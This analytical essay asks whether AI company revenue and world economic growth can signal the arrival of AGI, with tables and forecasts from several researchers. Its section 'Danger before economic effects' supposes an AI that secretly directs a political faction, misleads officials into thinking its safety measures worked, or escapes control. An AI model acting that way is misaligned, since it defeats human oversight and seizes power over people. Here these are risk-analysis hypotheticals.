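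The disagreement is therefore about what else could explain the sales. Bouchard thinks they are consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful narrow AI products that will not soon lead to AGI. Schubert finds the bubble explanation more convincing for share prices than for purchases, because a bubble in purchases would mean that people who use AI every day are wrong about its value. That is a fair answer to the bubble explanation, but it does not address narrow AI, because customers could value narrow AI correctly and still buy huge amounts of it.

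One participant in the discussion of Larsen's argument guessed that the world already spends about $10 trillion a year on engineering, medical, legal and similar expertise. Narrow AI only slightly better than today's might earn that much after another decade of adoption, even if it remained poor at comedy, manual work or AI research.

Kokotajlo at first replied that a company with $10 trillion in revenue would have to sell AI to nearly every industry, and that any major weakness in its AI would shut it out of some of them. But he agreed that AI not too different from today's might reach that revenue in a decade, and limited the argument to the next few years. If Anthropic or OpenAI earned $10 trillion by 2029, slightly improved versions of current models could not explain it, because there would not have been time to build products around them, reorganize industries and outcompete established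 firms. AI that could directly replace professionals would need much less of this preparation.

To reach $10 trillion by the end of 2029, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about fivefold a year from its current $81 billion. To reach the same figure in ten years, it would have to grow 62% a year. Kokotajlo's answer makes sense of the difference, since factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. That answer is weaker if AI speeds up its own adoption. A model that was very good at connecting itself to a firm's software could spread quickly even if it couldn't do most of the firm's work.

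For the argument to hold, the revenue must also come from AI's own work. Walmart's revenue is about $700 billion a year, seven times the bottom of Larsen's range, and most of it comes from reselling other companies' goods. An AI company that moved into retail could pass several of these thresholds without improving its models.

### Whether such AI would bring 30% growth

People now earn $20 trillion a year for the remote work in Erdil's calculation. If AI took over all of it, world output would rise by those wages minus the price of the AI, under the assumptions of the earlier labour-replacement example.

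| AI's price compared with wages | AI revenue | Gain in world output | Addition to yearly growth if the change takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $18 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.3 points |
| 50% | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | 1.6 points |
| 10% | $2 trillion | $18 trillion | 2.8 points |

The economy with the most AI revenue gains the least from AI. When AI is priced at 90% of human wages, its revenue comes close to Erdil's threshold but growth barely changes, much as high health care spending in the United States does little to raise growth.

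Erdil gives reasons to expect AI to be expensive at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but he estimated that they were less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. The more recently AI has learned a kind of work, the smaller its advantage tends to be. He therefore expects AI that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing at first as the brains it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, equal to only about four million human brains at Erdil's estimate of 10^15 each.

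But the table covers only work that people already do. The growth models instead produce explosive growth by letting the number of digital workers increase along with output. If AI cost 90% as much as a person but companies could build billions of digital workers, the economy could eventually grow much faster. Companies would first have to build the chips, power stations and factories, so the acceleration could come years after AI revenue reached the threshold.

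Physical work would hold growth back too. By Erdil's figures, jobs that people cannot do from home account for 54% of US wages. But growth could still accelerate temporarily. Davidson's model allows a fourfold gain from cognitive labour alone, which would be enough for about five years of 30% growth if the economy could achieve that gain quickly enough.

Regulation could slow the change further. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes a view that governments will stop AI from transforming housing or medicine unless AI becomes powerful enough to change politics. If laws held a third of the economy to 3% growth, the rest would have to grow about 43% a year for total growth to reach 30%. The bottleneck effect would make that rate even harder to reach.

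Matthew Barnett, the more optimistic of the two researchers on the podcast, was only 70–80% sure that AI would push growth above 30% if it were as good as people at everything and as cheap to run as a brain-sized computer. He expected sufficiently capable AI in about 10–15 years, but 30% growth in about 20 years or slightly more.

Economists are far more doubtful. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Schubert describes, economists considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms the best people in research, coding and leadership and handles nearly all physical tasks. They still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Schubert suspects that they had not fully absorbed the scenario or thought much about how AI affects growth. Kevin Kuruc replied that the survey seemed to have chosen economists who work on that subject, and that 3.5% might be twice the growth they would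 expect without AI.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with models in which machines do all the work and build more machines, unless the economists assumed regulation or very slow adoption. David Mathers drew the simpler lesson that someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting explosive growth.

### Fast growth with little AI revenue

In the same discussion as his answer about $10 trillion, Kokotajlo argued that a company that built AGI would quickly reach $1 trillion a year in revenue, then $10 trillion, then $100 trillion. That assumes the company sells its AI and that competitors don't force the price down.

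Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could make AI revenue a poor guide to AI's effect on economic growth. Suppose a manufacturer downloads one for free, buys $1 million worth of chips to run it, and saves $10 million a year. AI developers' revenue doesn't change, because the manufacturer pays them nothing. The chipmaker's revenue rises by $1 million, which is an advantage of Erdil's choice of Nvidia. If thousands of companies did the same, economic growth could speed up while AI developers earned very little.

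A developer could also keep its best AI for itself. If it used the AI to design medicines and sold them, the income would count as pharmaceutical revenue. A government might use its own AI to plan railways or run its tax office. National accounts mostly value public services at what they cost to provide, so cheaper administration could even look like lower output.

A world economy growing 30% a year would need enormous numbers of machines, whoever owned the AI. The acceleration would therefore be visible in factories, power stations and chip sales even if it didn't appear in AI developers' accounts. AI research inside a single company would be harder to notice because it could start with existing data centers.

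### Danger before economic effects

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the most important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before world economic growth rises, so people who worry about losing control of AI have a further reason not to wait for a rise in growth or revenue.

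Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Kokotajlo compared using GDP trends to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict fossil fuel consumption, because both mean predicting a cause from its delayed effect.

AI has to be cheap enough to replace workers in millions of jobs to speed up the world economy, but one very capable system might be enough to gain political power. Kokotajlo imagined an AI that secretly directs a political faction and costs $1 million a day to run. That is $365 million a year, less than 0.3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. An AI with harmful aims might need to do even less, such as persuading officials that the safety measures applied to it had worked and that the remaining critics were paranoid.

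Economic change also takes time, because companies have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. Conquest can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret, in which case neither GWP nor AI revenue would reflect what it could do.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and controlled the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear who would dominate the world. Yet world economic growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. The example shows that a decisive change in power can come long before faster growth, but it involved people conquering other people over centuries, so it is weak evidence about how likely this is with AI. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily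 on it and accepts that the point of no return might instead come at the same time as faster growth or years later.

AI revenue could give a warning in some of these cases even if GWP did not. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies make large profits from weaker AI for years before it affects world growth, and these profits help alarm the public. More powerful AI then passes the point of no return, and growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. In another scenario, a government takes over a country's main computing centers and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AGI is too expensive for ordinary jobs, so it earns little before it escapes control.

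### Which inferences hold

Very high revenue is good evidence of very capable AI if companies reach it within a few years and it comes from work the AI does. If reaching the same revenue takes a decade, narrow AI could explain it. In either case, an extrapolated total adds no evidence beyond the revenue companies have already earned.

Capable AI would accelerate growth tenfold only if further conditions were met. The AI must cost much less than the workers it replaces, or companies must be able to multiply it quickly. Displaced workers must find other productive work while their labour is still scarce, and physical and legal limits must be overcome within years. Someone who accepted both Erdil's 30% chance that AI will do all remote work within ten years and Barnett's 70–80% chance that capable AI would lead to explosive growth would put the probability of explosive growth from remote-work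 AI at about 24% at most. Even this estimate is generous, because Barnett's figure was for AI that can also do physical work.

Fast economic growth reliably indicates high AI revenue only if developers sell their AI and can keep prices up. Low revenue is even weaker evidence. Businesses are then probably not yet buying AI to do most of their work, but a powerful system could still exist that its owner has never offered for sale.
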